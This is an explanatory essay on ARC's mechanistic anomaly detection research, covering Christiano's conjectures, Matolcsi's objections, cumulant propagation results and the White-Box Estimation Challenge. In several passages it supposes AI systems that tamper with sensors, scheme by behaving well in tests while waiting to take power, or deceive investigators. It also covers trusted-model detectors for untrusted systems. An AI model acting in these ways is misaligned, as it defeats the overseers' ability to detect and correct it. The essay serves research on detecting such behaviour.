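Mechanistic anomaly detection requires an explanation of past behavior and an efficient way to tell whether a new case arose for the same reason. In 2022 Christiano stated two conjectures about this for ARC. The first, tractability of explanation, is that an algorithm can efficiently find explanations specific enough to distinguish good actions from bad ones that look the same. The second, tractability of discrimination, is that an algorithm can efficiently find a discriminator, meaning a procedure that tells these actions apart.

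Christiano considered a failure of discrimination the deeper problem. If no efficient discriminator exists, a developer could have perfect labels for any number of complicated situations and still be unable to train a network to recognize tampering. He had neither a strong argument that the conjectures hold in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

His test case was the Fermat test for primes. To test a number n, we pick a smaller number a, raise it to the power n, and divide by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Course notes from MIT give two examples where n is not prime. With n = 91 and a = 2, the remainder is 37, so 91 fails. The number 341, which is 11 × 31, passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3.

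Carmichael numbers pass for every choice of a, although they are not prime. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560.

A number can therefore pass the test for two different reasons. Suppose an AI system uses the Fermat test to search for a large prime with some additional property. If that property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search may well find a Carmichael number instead. In Christiano's analogy, a system that searches for actions that make the cameras show happy people may find one that tampers with the cameras.

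An efficient discriminator does exist for primes. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that if n is prime, only two remainders, 1 and n − 1, have squares that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For example, dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² is 4,489, which is one more than 8 × 561. So 67 is a third remainder with this property, and 561 cannot be prime.

But mathematicians had no such test until the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive one automatically from the Fermat test. A network might likewise learn to predict what the cameras will show before any training method could find the discriminator. Christiano knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that were impossible to distinguish efficiently, but he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture was both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. He thought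 the lack of counterexamples was weak evidence, partly because "different mechanisms" has no precise definition.

Obfuscation also limits how strong the conjecture can be. An algorithm that could turn any finished network into a discriminator would have to work on obfuscated networks too, which Christiano finds implausible. He therefore allows the algorithm to use advice that is no harder to learn than the network was. The problem is then again what a search can learn during training, and how much computation it needs.

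### The alignment tax

If E works, the train-and-explain conjecture allows it to take any fixed multiple of the training time. ARC's figure of a 100% alignment tax applies if that multiple is one. The table shows how much the multiple matters.

| Cost of E as a multiple of training | Alignment tax | Share of a fixed budget left for training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 1,000% | 9% |
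| 100 | 10,000% | 1% |

If the multiple were 100, a developer that built explanations could train with only about a hundredth of the computation used by a competitor with the same budget. Every row of the table is consistent with O(Time(T)). ARC has not estimated the multiple, and would struggle to do so before it has an E for a realistic network.

In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano sets his own standard, writing that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training. Even a small difference in scaling would ruin a method. If the compute needed for E grew as training compute to the power 1.1, E would need 100 times as much compute as training for a run of 10²⁰ operations, and about 400 times as much for a run of 10²⁶.

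The 100% also doesn't include the computation needed to use π. Suppose a training step takes as much computation as running the network 1,000 times, and G takes as much as 10,000 runs. Calling G after every step would then take ten times as much computation as the training, while calling it after every thousandth step would add only 1%. Training the network to lower the estimate would take more, because gradient descent also has to calculate how the estimate depends on each parameter.

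All these figures assume that E is there from the first step. Matolcsi worries that by the time ARC has a working method, companies may no longer train their models from scratch. A company might only be doing further training on a base model from 2024, which nobody was explaining when it was first trained. When he left ARC, he thought its position was that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to start again with a new model.

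If training the base model took 1 unit of compute and the further training takes 0.1, starting again would take 1.1 units for training and, with a multiple of one, another 1.1 for E. The total of 2.2 units is 22 times what the company had planned to use. If the company had kept its code, data and random seed, E could follow an exact replay of the original run, but the replay would take as much compute as a new run. Using saved copies of the weights from different stages of training would take less compute, but nobody has shown how many copies E would need, or whether the structure that matters would still be recognizable in them.

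### Whether explaining is harder than finding

Keeping the compute needed for E close to that needed for training depends on the hypothesis that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Christiano rates the chance that this is true at "less than 50-50". He calls it a bold hypothesis about scaling laws, meaning how the compute needed for each task grows as phenomena become more complex.

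One reader objected that this sounded like a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano replied that the two are not really related. For example, if P = NP were true in a practical form, someone who had only an obfuscated program could recover a readable one. ARC doesn't need this ability if E has access to each step as the program is built. It then needs E only to keep up with a search that has already succeeded, which is a much weaker requirement.

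Christiano hopes that gradient descent can be used to explain what it finds, and his evidence comes from the history of mathematics and science. Someone who simulates billiard balls might expect them to spread evenly over the table, but find more of them on one side. Someone else might expect a search algorithm to solve 1% of a set of puzzles and see it solve 99%. Christiano writes that in essentially every case like this, people eventually understood the result well enough for their calculations to roughly match the experiment.

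This record is better evidence that explanations exist than that they are easy to find. Finding one can take a long time. Fermat stated the theorem behind his test in 1640, more than three centuries before mathematicians had an efficient test that catches Carmichael numbers. The record may also be biased towards phenomena that people could explain, since those are the ones that reach textbooks. Even so, it includes at least one unexplained case, the Hadamard conjecture, which mathematicians believe is true.

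The inference from mathematicians to gradient descent is even weaker. Mathematicians use much the same skills to notice a pattern as to explain it. Gradient descent is good at finding networks that perform well, but nobody has shown that it is good at finding explanations. Christiano's hope depends on knowing how to set up the search for explanations, and we can't learn that from the history of mathematics.

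A chess program written by hand would be a more direct test. Christiano conjectures that writing an explanation of such a program by hand would not be much harder than designing the program. The explanation would have to predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. The opponent's behavior also affects the results, so it would need its own explanation. If the opponent were a neural network, gradient descent would have to find that explanation, and Christiano acknowledges that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks.

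## What the explanation would have to cover

Building an explanation can take roughly as little computation as training only if the search doesn't waste computation on things that need no explanation. Matolcsi's greatest worry about ARC's plan is that nobody knows how to decide what those things are. His colleagues at ARC often postponed their hardest questions until they could deal with this problem, and he came to think it was the most likely reason the project would fail. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand objections to its plans. Christiano replied in 2026, after ARC had revised the plan.

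### Facts that nothing in the network explains

If a user types "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model, the model continues with "Obama". The network has only learned that the second word usually follows the first. It contains none of the history behind that pattern, such as Obama's victory in the 2008 US presidential election and the causes of that victory. Matolcsi calls the pattern an empirical regularity, a fact about the data that nothing inside the network explains further.

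We have to accept many facts of this kind in an explanation π, and it is hard to know where to stop. Suppose a model behaves nicely in every test where it is prompted to. If we recorded this as one more pattern the model learned from its data, the explanation would be useless for safety, because a deceptive model would produce the same pattern.

### Capacity allocation

Matolcsi writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that it is always "a little fuzzy" what it means to have explained a model's behavior well enough. As he understood ARC's thinking in early 2025, it intended to score each fact by how important it was to explain, rather than divide facts into those that need explaining and those that don't. The search would have a fixed budget, set as a percentage of the model's training compute, and would find the easiest and most important parts of the explanation first. ARC hoped that by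 the time the budget ran out, the explanation would cover everything that could hide deception. Capacity allocation is the problem of making the search use its budget this way.

The formal language for explanations would have to treat "Obama follows Barack" almost as an axiom, so that there was nothing to gain from searching for a deeper cause. It would also have to make it easy to break "the model behaves nicely in tests" into "the model wants power" and "pretending to be nice helps it get power", if the model did reason this way. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for such a language and doubted that one was possible.

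His main example is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. It uses both facts in its decisions but has no theory that connects them. An explanation of its behavior has to include both facts, and by most standards it would be better if it derived both from gravity. But a score that rewarded this connection would push the search toward rederiving Newton's theory, which the model never had. Such discoveries could take far more computation than training the model did, and the search might run out of compute before it reached anything relevant to deception.

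One possible remedy is to explain only how the model thinks, not what it believes about the world. Matolcsi doubts that the two can be separated. Some beliefs about the world also matter for safety. If a model were waiting for a signal to start a coup, a developer would want to know how likely the signal was to appear, and might need to understand what future inputs the model expects. A model's thinking may also contain many puzzles, as human psychology does, and the search could waste effort on those instead of on physics.

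Matolcsi concludes that the score would probably have to reward explaining only what the model itself knows. He worries that this treats the model too much like a person and may not make sense. ARC was then studying small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and it is hard to say what such a network "understands".

### Copying the trade-offs of gradient descent

One commenter on Matolcsi's post replied that gradient descent already solves a problem like this. A network has too few parameters to memorize "apples fall", "pears fall" and every similar fact separately, so training replaces them with a general rule, yet the network still memorizes that "Obama" follows "Barack". Nobody has to specify which facts to generalize and which to memorize, because reducing the loss determines this. A score for explanations would only need to make the same trade-offs, accepting a fact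 without explanation wherever the network had memorized it.

In Matolcsi's example, gradient descent stored the apples and the Moon as two separate facts, so the explanation would do the same and the search would never look for gravity. The commenter expected deception to be different because a deceptive model deceives intentionally. Its deception would come from reasoning, not from a bare fact that gradient descent stored, so the explanation would have to include that reasoning.

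This did not persuade Matolcsi. He thinks of deep learning as roughly a preference for simple models, combined with evidence from data, and he is not very surprised that this allocates capacity well. But a preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily rule out models that scheme, meaning that they behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. The search for explanations must also reliably explain scheming, even though scheming is irrelevant to the model's performance, while devoting no resources to anything else that is irrelevant. He sees no reason why copying gradient descent would make the search single out scheming.

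Part of a schemer's reasoning does affect its performance. Suppose a model works out what its testers want and provides it, because it is waiting for a chance to take power. An explanation of why the model does well has to include how it works out what the testers want. But it doesn't have to include the motive, since a model that did the same thing in order to be helpful would perform equally well. A score based only on performance would therefore not favor explanations that include the motive. The commenter's argument covers the apples and the Moon, but not this case, which worries Matolcsi most.

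### Working backwards from a catastrophe

ARC also considered defining what counts as a catastrophe and explaining only what is relevant to it. Most of ARC's theoretical work in Matolcsi's last six months there relied on this idea. In an example from ARC, a powerful AI assistant suggests actions for engineering projects, and a catastrophe detector flags any that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device.

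ARC assumed a detector that is reliable but too slow to run on every suggestion. If the detector were as fast as the assistant, a developer could block every suggestion it flagged and wouldn't need an explanation. Matolcsi describes how developers might get such a detector. Let U be a strong model that they don't trust, and T a weaker model that they do. If T has enough time to reason about each of U's actions, it may be able to recognize every catastrophic one. T with this extra time is the slow detector, C.

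The search would treat U and C as a single network and look for an explanation of why its output is so rarely "catastrophic". ARC hoped to trace this output back through C to the parts of U that could produce a catastrophe. The search could then focus on U's deceptive reasoning and ignore unrelated content, such as its beliefs about apples.

Matolcsi objects that ARC had no plan for tracing the output back, so he didn't feel the detector brought a solution much closer. He also doubts some of the assumptions behind C. It is unclear how much smarter a model can become by thinking for longer, and T might not remain trustworthy if many copies of it debated each other for a very long time. ARC mostly saw C as a temporary assumption that it hoped to drop.

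Another commenter asked whether a detector could at least avoid the problem of empirical regularities. If a generative network also supplies the inputs, then "how often does the assistant cause a catastrophe?" is a purely mathematical question. Matolcsi agreed that this was part of the appeal, but he listed several problems:

- An assistant that searches the web or talks to people is not a closed mathematical system.
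- The search has to start during pretraining, when a model is still learning to predict text, and it is unclear which mathematical statement it should explain at that stage.
- Someone has to train the input generator on real data, and the search might waste its budget explaining why the generator produces the inputs it does.

On the last point, the commenter suggested building an explanation of the generator while it trains, which should add little to the total work. Matolcsi answered that this only moves the problem to the generator, which has learned from real data, so its explanation will contain empirical regularities too. The commenter had already conceded this.

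### Explaining everything computational

In his 2026 reply, Christiano drops an assumption behind many of these difficulties. In 2025 ARC expected to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano now considers this dangerous, because ARC would then have no clear reason not to accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation too.

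ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, such as two chess programs playing each other. In Christiano's example, a chess model is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent if it loses its queen. The rules of chess and the two programs determine this figure, so in principle we can calculate it, and ARC wants to derive such figures from the workings of the system. If the model normally won half its games, it would win 1.9% of them without its queen. Playing a thousand games would measure this rate with a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points, and an estimator using the same amount of computation would have to be more accurate.

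This goal is harder to reach, but ARC can no longer excuse a failure to explain part of a chess model by calling that part an empirical regularity.

Christiano also thinks the search for explanations no longer needs anything like capacity allocation, because π now covers all the structure the network has learned. That structure includes a schemer's motive, so nobody has to decide whether the motive is important enough to explain.

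This answers Matolcsi's question about what π should contain, but his objection still applies to the search. ARC judges π by how well it can be used to answer typical questions about the network. A mechanism that matters only in 2032 may have almost no effect on those answers, so the search may leave it out. ARC has not shown what would prevent this.

The revision also answers a question about pretraining, which Matolcsi believed still used most of the training compute. When he was at ARC, the plan was to explain why the model predicts text well, in a form general enough to adapt to any later behavior, such as keeping a diamond safe. He accepted that this was possible in theory, because a little further training can direct a pretrained model's general abilities to a particular task, and the explanation might be equally adaptable. But he found the prospect very daunting.

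Because π no longer targets a particular behavior, researchers don't have to choose one during pretraining. But this doesn't make the task smaller, and Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look "a lot more ambitious".

### Learning about the data

Nobody can calculate from a model's weights how often people will ask it for homework help rather than relationship advice. We have to measure this, which seems to conflict with ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Winer, who gives this example for ARC, replies that gradient descent has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimized nature this way. ARC is therefore willing to learn about the data from samples as long as it analyzes the model mechanistically.

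Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data. The distinction is also less clear when a model's inputs come from other AI systems, since training has optimized those systems too.

In Winer's simplest example, the model f takes a single number x, which comes from a normal distribution with a known variance but an unknown mean. We have T samples of x. Sampling would average f over these samples. Winer instead uses them to estimate the mean of x, then mechanistically calculates the average of f over the normal distribution with that estimated mean. Both methods have an expected squared error proportional to 1/T, but the constant of proportionality is smaller for Winer's method.

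If the standard deviation of x is 1 and T is large, the two errors are approximately:

- sampling: Var(f) / T
- estimating the mean first: Cov(x, f)² / T

The second can never be larger than the first, and they are equal only if f is a straight line. The second can be much smaller when f measures a rare event. Suppose the true mean is 0, and f is 1 when x is above 4 and 0 otherwise. The average of f is then about one in 32,000. With 10,000 samples, direct sampling will usually find none above 4 and return an estimate of zero. But the same samples give the mean to within about 0.01, which is enough to calculate the average of f with a typical error of 4%. The squared error of this calculation is about 1,800 times smaller than that of direct sampling.

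This improvement depends on x having a normal distribution. Suppose one input in 1,000 instead comes from a distribution that is three times as wide. About ten of the 10,000 samples would come from it, and we might easily miss them. Yet values above 4 would be nearly four times as common as we had calculated. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano accepts that the learned description of the data has to generalize well. Even if the analysis of the model is perfect, an error in that description may make the estimate of a rare failure wrong.

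Real inputs are much harder to describe than a single number. Winer suggests starting from a broad family of possible distributions, such as all those a certain kind of generative network could produce, and using the samples to narrow it down.

### A preference for simple facts

Learning facts from data could bring back the original problem. If "the model behaves nicely when asked" counted as a fact about the data, nobody would look for the mechanism behind it. Christiano answers that ARC will prefer simpler facts. A model needs only a tiny fraction of its parameters to represent "Obama follows Barack", but "the model M always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is about as complicated as M itself. It could be a fact about the data if some process had generated random inputs and discarded those on which M misbehaved. Christiano thinks no reasonable learning method would adopt such a complicated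 hypothesis.

ARC instead wants a huge collection of simple facts from which it can derive the model's performance. Sometimes a behavior has no explanation simpler than the behavior itself. If we choose a function at random and train a network to reproduce its values, the only explanation of those values is a list of them. But Christiano expects any model capable of misalignment to contain machinery for planning, memory and inference. The behavior of this machinery is a fact about computation, so ARC would have to explain it.

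The preference for simple facts works only if we measure complexity without using M's weights. The estimator has those weights, and with them "discard every input on which M misbehaves" becomes a short rule. We can reasonably exclude such rules for data collected before M existed, because M cannot have influenced that data. The case for excluding them is weaker in reinforcement learning, where a model's actions affect its later inputs.

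Christiano concedes that capacity allocation is still a problem here, because ARC has to decide which facts about the data to learn, and it wants roughly the facts that the model learned. Since the model learned by reducing its loss, Christiano argues that a description of the data good enough to predict that loss should include everything the model could have learned from the data.

The apples and the Moon now belong to the description of the data, which can record them as two separate facts. The earlier argument about copying gradient descent is more convincing for this task, because gradient descent already learns well from data and this part of the plan doesn't have to single out scheming. But Christiano says only that the description would include at least what the model could have learned. It might include much more, and learning the rest would add to the alignment tax.

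In 2025 one of ARC's researchers suggested to Matolcsi that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would probably be useful even if the two planned applications had to change. Matolcsi replied that the framework would still have to deal with empirical regularities. The researcher came to agree that it would for any realistic use in alignment, because any model that poses a realistic risk will have learned from real data. But the researcher preferred to define explanations first, because that would make the questions about data more concrete. Some work on both would continue in parallel.

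Christiano is more confident. He believes that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail to explain networks in purely computational settings, and that if it succeeds there, it could test its ideas about real data fairly quickly. ARC has no such test yet. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

### Tools, the internet and other people

A model's success may also depend on things outside it. If it runs code, its success depends partly on the Python interpreter working. If it searches the web or talks to people, its success depends on what is on the internet and how people behave. No analysis of the weights could cover all of this. Matolcsi recalls that ARC decided the explanation should include as much about these things as the model has learned.

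He never understood how this fits with ARC's aim of explaining why the model actually succeeds. An explanation that can use only the model's beliefs seems to explain why the model expects to succeed instead. A model could be right about its success for the wrong reasons, and it may have no beliefs about the reasons.

Christiano replies that ARC does want to explain the actual success, and that the explanation will include facts about the environment. One might be that typing an expression into a calculator gives the right answer. ARC would learn these facts by training a system to predict intermediate quantities, such as the calculator's results, and would check them against what really happens rather than against the model's beliefs. This resolves the apparent contradiction. The remaining difficulty is learning enough about the internet and human behavior, which is much harder than learning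 about a calculator.

### Explanations that appeal to goals

People often explain events by someone's goals, which Matolcsi calls a teleological explanation. For example, he expects to find food in a shop because the shop has competent employees whose job is to stock the shelves, even though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He sees no other way to keep explanations short in a world full of people and AI systems.

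But such an explanation can hide what ARC wants to detect. Suppose we say the cameras show a diamond because a very competent AI guard has the goal of making them show one. That explanation is true whether the guard protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The same problem arises if the guard builds another AI system or hires people to help. Matolcsi didn't know how much of an explanation could safely take this form.

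The revised plan rules out such explanations for the guard itself, because ARC now has to explain all of the guard's computation. In Christiano's chess example, ARC's system would never report that a model is not "trying" to win, because it has no concept of trying. But its estimate of the model's chance of winning would be lower in games where the model wasn't trying, because the explanation would include whatever mechanism made it play worse.

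For takeover attempts, Christiano suggests estimating how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. The estimate should rise sharply when a model begins to take over, unless the model could also deceive the investigators. To make deception harder, we could ask what a major investigation would find if people first shut down every AI system. Christiano thinks reliable answers to such questions would give ARC most of what it wants, but that the method is far from foolproof.

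He agrees with Matolcsi that if a model builds a successor, both we and the model will be uncertain whether the successor is aligned. ARC hopes to give AI researchers the same alignment techniques that it gives human researchers, but it doesn't promise that every later system will be aligned. Matolcsi's objection therefore still applies to work that a model delegates.

The diamond raises a further difficulty because a developer cares about the diamond itself, not just what investigators would see. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asks how we would know whether a mechanism labelled "diamond" tracks real diamonds, pictures of them or the habits of the people who labelled the data. ARC is working on computational questions, which have exact definitions, and plans to move on to observable events later. Christiano hopes to identify things that nobody can define precisely, such as the diamond,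 as whatever causes certain patterns in our observations. He has some ideas about why this should work, but says they are "far from a complete story".

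## What has been achieved on actual networks

ARC has so far beaten sampling mostly on untrained networks, whose weights are random. Gradient descent has put no structure into these weights, so the estimator G does not need an explanation π. Trained networks are much harder, and the largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

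Cumulant propagation estimates a network's average output without running the network on any inputs. It starts from summary statistics of the inputs, called cumulants, and uses the weights to predict each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances (a covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together). Cumulants of third and higher order measure how a distribution departs from the normal bell curve, for which they are all zero.

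Each neuron first adds up the activations from the previous layer, multiplied by its weights. The cumulants of this sum follow exactly from the cumulants of its terms. The neuron then applies its activation function, which in ARC's main tests is ReLU. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A few cumulants of the sum are not enough to determine the cumulants of the output exactly, so the algorithm approximates them. The version that tracks only means, variances and covariances treats the sums as normally distributed.

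Suppose a network has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first layer, neuron A receives x₁ and neuron B receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. In the second layer, neuron C receives A's activation minus B's. We want the average activation of C.

1. The sums that reach A and B both have mean 0 and variance 1 (for B, 0.6² + 0.8² = 1). Their covariance is 0.6, because they share x₁.
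2. ReLU turns a normal quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 into one with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. For the covariance, the algorithm multiplies the old value by each neuron's probability of being switched on: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.
3. The sum that reaches C has mean 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 and variance 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.38.
4. If this sum were normal, ReLU would give C an average activation of about 0.25.

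The true average is 0.18. If we had ignored the covariance between A and B, we would have estimated 0.33. Most of the remaining error comes from step 4, because the sum that reaches C is far from normally distributed. It is exactly 0 whenever A and B are both off, which happens on 35% of inputs.

This error is smaller in wide networks. The input to a neuron that sums 256 randomly weighted activations is much closer to normally distributed than the input to C, and higher-order cumulants can correct for most of the remaining difference. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, ARC's researchers find that tracking cumulants up to order K in a network with n neurons per layer gives a squared error that falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. With K = 3, doubling the width divides the squared error by eight.

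ARC first described cumulant propagation in 2022, but a naive version of it can't compete with sampling. The shortcut in step 2 works for covariances because two different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly related, so the terms it drops are tiny. But every neuron is perfectly correlated with itself. In the example, the shortcut would give A a variance of 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 instead of 0.34, and a wider network would have the same problem. The 2026 algorithm calculates such terms separately. When K is odd, it also tracks one extra number that summarizes the next order of cumulants. When the researchers removed these two refinements, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling. According to ARC, its researchers discovered the refinements only because they had made beating sampling their goal.

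### Tests on wide random networks

A sampler needs about 1/ε² runs of the network to reach a squared error of ε². In a network of width n, each run takes about n² operations per layer, so the total grows as n²/ε². The researchers proved that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε². The proof applies when the number of layers is fixed and the width grows. It also requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n², and it covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The researchers believe they could extend it to other functions.

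This kind of proof gives no guarantee for any particular width, so the team also tested the algorithm on random ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. With four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard method that spreads its samples more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

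The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The researchers conjecture that the squared error, measured relative to the variance of the output, grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their test results roughly match this. Sampling doesn't get less accurate with depth.

For rare events, the team changed the last activation function so that each final neuron outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3, which can be very small. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error of under 30%. With the same amount of computation, sampling would almost always produce no such event and give an estimate of zero. Cumulant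 propagation remained the best method tested until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million, but by then it was hardly better than always guessing zero, so it would fall far short of estimating a failure rate of one in a trillion.

The researchers also trained "student" networks of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16. One student learned by ordinary gradient descent, which estimates the loss from samples, and another by gradient descent on the loss estimated by cumulant propagation. The second method worked but used computation slightly less efficiently. One possible reason is that cumulant propagation has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Another is that sampling errors vary from step to step and tend to cancel out, while errors from cumulant propagation can push the student in the same direction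 every time.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When running time was measured instead, the algorithms still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers but often lost in deeper ones, because they spent most of their time on a small share of their operations, which the team had implemented inefficiently. The researchers think more programming work would fix this. It would not remove the other restrictions, which are random weights, normally distributed inputs, and networks that are wide compared with their depth.

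ARC has also developed mechanistic estimators that compete with sampling on some averages that don't involve a network. One is the probability that a random point satisfies a long list of random linear conditions. Each condition confines the point to one side of a flat boundary (a half-space), and the probability is the average of a product with one factor per condition. These products, like random networks, contain no learned structure.

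### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, opened a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms. Each entry is a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of every neuron in the last layer. Its score, where lower is better, is its squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it uses, or by a fixed minimum share if it uses less. The prizes came to $50,000 for the first main phase and $100,000 for the second, which includes $20,000 for the idea that most advances ARC's research. Entrants could use any method, but ARC predicts in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms will avoid sampling entirely.

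AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that in Phase 1, by contrast, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The Phase 1 networks were 256 neurons wide and had 32 layers, and the budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times.

One popular variation replaced random inputs with a designed set of directions in 256-dimensional space. The full set has 66,048 directions, in opposite pairs. Each pair lies along a line, and the lines form 129 groups of 256. Lines within a group are all at right angles to each other, and lines from different groups always meet at the same angle. This covers the space more evenly than random points do. The same set works for every network, so the method requires no knowledge of the weights. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry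 that used this approach and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

Other entrants added some analysis of the network. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that many of them skipped neurons that had never switched on in a trial run. Team Puffi's best entry also used statistics calculated partway through the network to correct the sampled result, which reduced its error by 17.6%. The entry scored about seven times better than plain sampling.

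The same team submitted a separate entry based on cumulant propagation. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports that it scored about two and a half times worse than plain sampling, even though its error in the last layer was 77% lower than that of ARC's own third-order method. According to jamesrahenry, another entrant tested how well any method that tracks only means and covariances could do by giving an estimator the exact values of both at every layer, which no real entry would have. Even then, its score would have been less than twice as good as Team Puffi's best. With exact third- and fourth-order values for each neuron as well, the score would have been about eleven times better than Team Puffi's best, so higher-order methods had much more room to improve.

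ARC's conjecture about depth roughly explains the poor results of cumulant propagation in Phase 1. L/n was 32/256, or 1/8, so with K = 3 the relative squared error should be around (1/8)³, or 1/512, ignoring a constant factor, compared with 1/65,000 for a sampler with 65,000 runs.

For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. L/n fell to 1/64, the same ratio as in ARC's tests, which used four layers and a width of 256. The same calculation now gives a relative squared error of about 1/262,000, while the budget still allowed about 65,000 samples.

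This time cumulant propagation did very well. An entrant called 504aldo was about tenth on the public leaderboard on 10 September 2026 with a version that tracks third-order cumulants and approximates some fourth-order ones. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo measures it as roughly 200 times better than sampling. ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation, but 504aldo compressed it to a quarter of the limit. Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

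Nearly all of the gain in accuracy after the first third-order version came from a pattern that 504aldo found by experiment. Using it roughly halved the error. Part of the fourth-order statistics was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant for each layer, so the program could reconstruct that part with very little computation. 504aldo fitted the constants to eight example networks and doesn't know why the pattern holds. The pattern is useful for the contest, but it moves the program away from ARC's ideal of a purely deductive estimate, because using it relies on the assumption that new networks will resemble those eight.

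The leader on that date had a score about twice as good as 504aldo's, or more than 400 times better than plain sampling. The leading entrants had not described their methods. Designed sampling had gained only a factor of about seven in Phase 1, so a lead this large suggests they were using the structure of the calculation, though it doesn't prove that they were. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the prizes depended on a separate test with new networks.

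Between the two phases, the networks became wider and shallower, and cumulant propagation overtook sampling. The organizers also raised the budget and tightened the rules on what code an entry could run, but ARC's conjecture about depth predicts a shift in this direction from the change in shape alone. Although ARC's matching sampling principle covers every architecture, the researchers say they do not know whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling on narrow, deep networks, even untrained ones.

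### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for efforts to understand networks completely. Each network performs a simple task with an exact right answer. ARC has spent the most time on those that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. These networks are recurrent, meaning they process one number at a time and update the same small set of hidden neurons after each.

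ARC counts such a network as explained when it can estimate the network's accuracy from the weights. At minimum, it must do this as efficiently as sampling. The stricter standard, full understanding, requires the total in surprise accounting to be no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. The table shows the three networks that ARC has analyzed in most detail. ARC also used what it learned from each one to build a better network by hand.

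| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built version | How far ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Fully |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 hidden neurons) | Partly |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. In ARC's hand-built version, one hidden neuron ends up holding the second number minus the first, and the other holds the first minus the second. If the difference is negative, the neuron holds 0. For the list 3, 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network correctly picks the first position.

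The trained network does almost the same thing, but for some inputs it weights the two numbers differently by about one part in 2,000. It can therefore make a mistake when the numbers are nearly equal. ARC used this difference to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The checks behind the calculation add up to about 40 bits of surprise, which is plausibly as much optimization as it took to find the network.

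ARC reached this result largely by brute force. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay on, so ARC could go through each combination of neurons in turn. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by treating parts of the network as approximately symmetrical, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, but brute force is infeasible for the 432-parameter network.

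There the researchers looked for neurons with a recognizable role. One neuron holds the largest number seen before the latest one. Others combine the latest number with the largest of those that remain when one particular recent number is left out. Such quantities are useful because leaving out the largest number in a list makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC's hand-built version uses ten of these quantities, one for each position.

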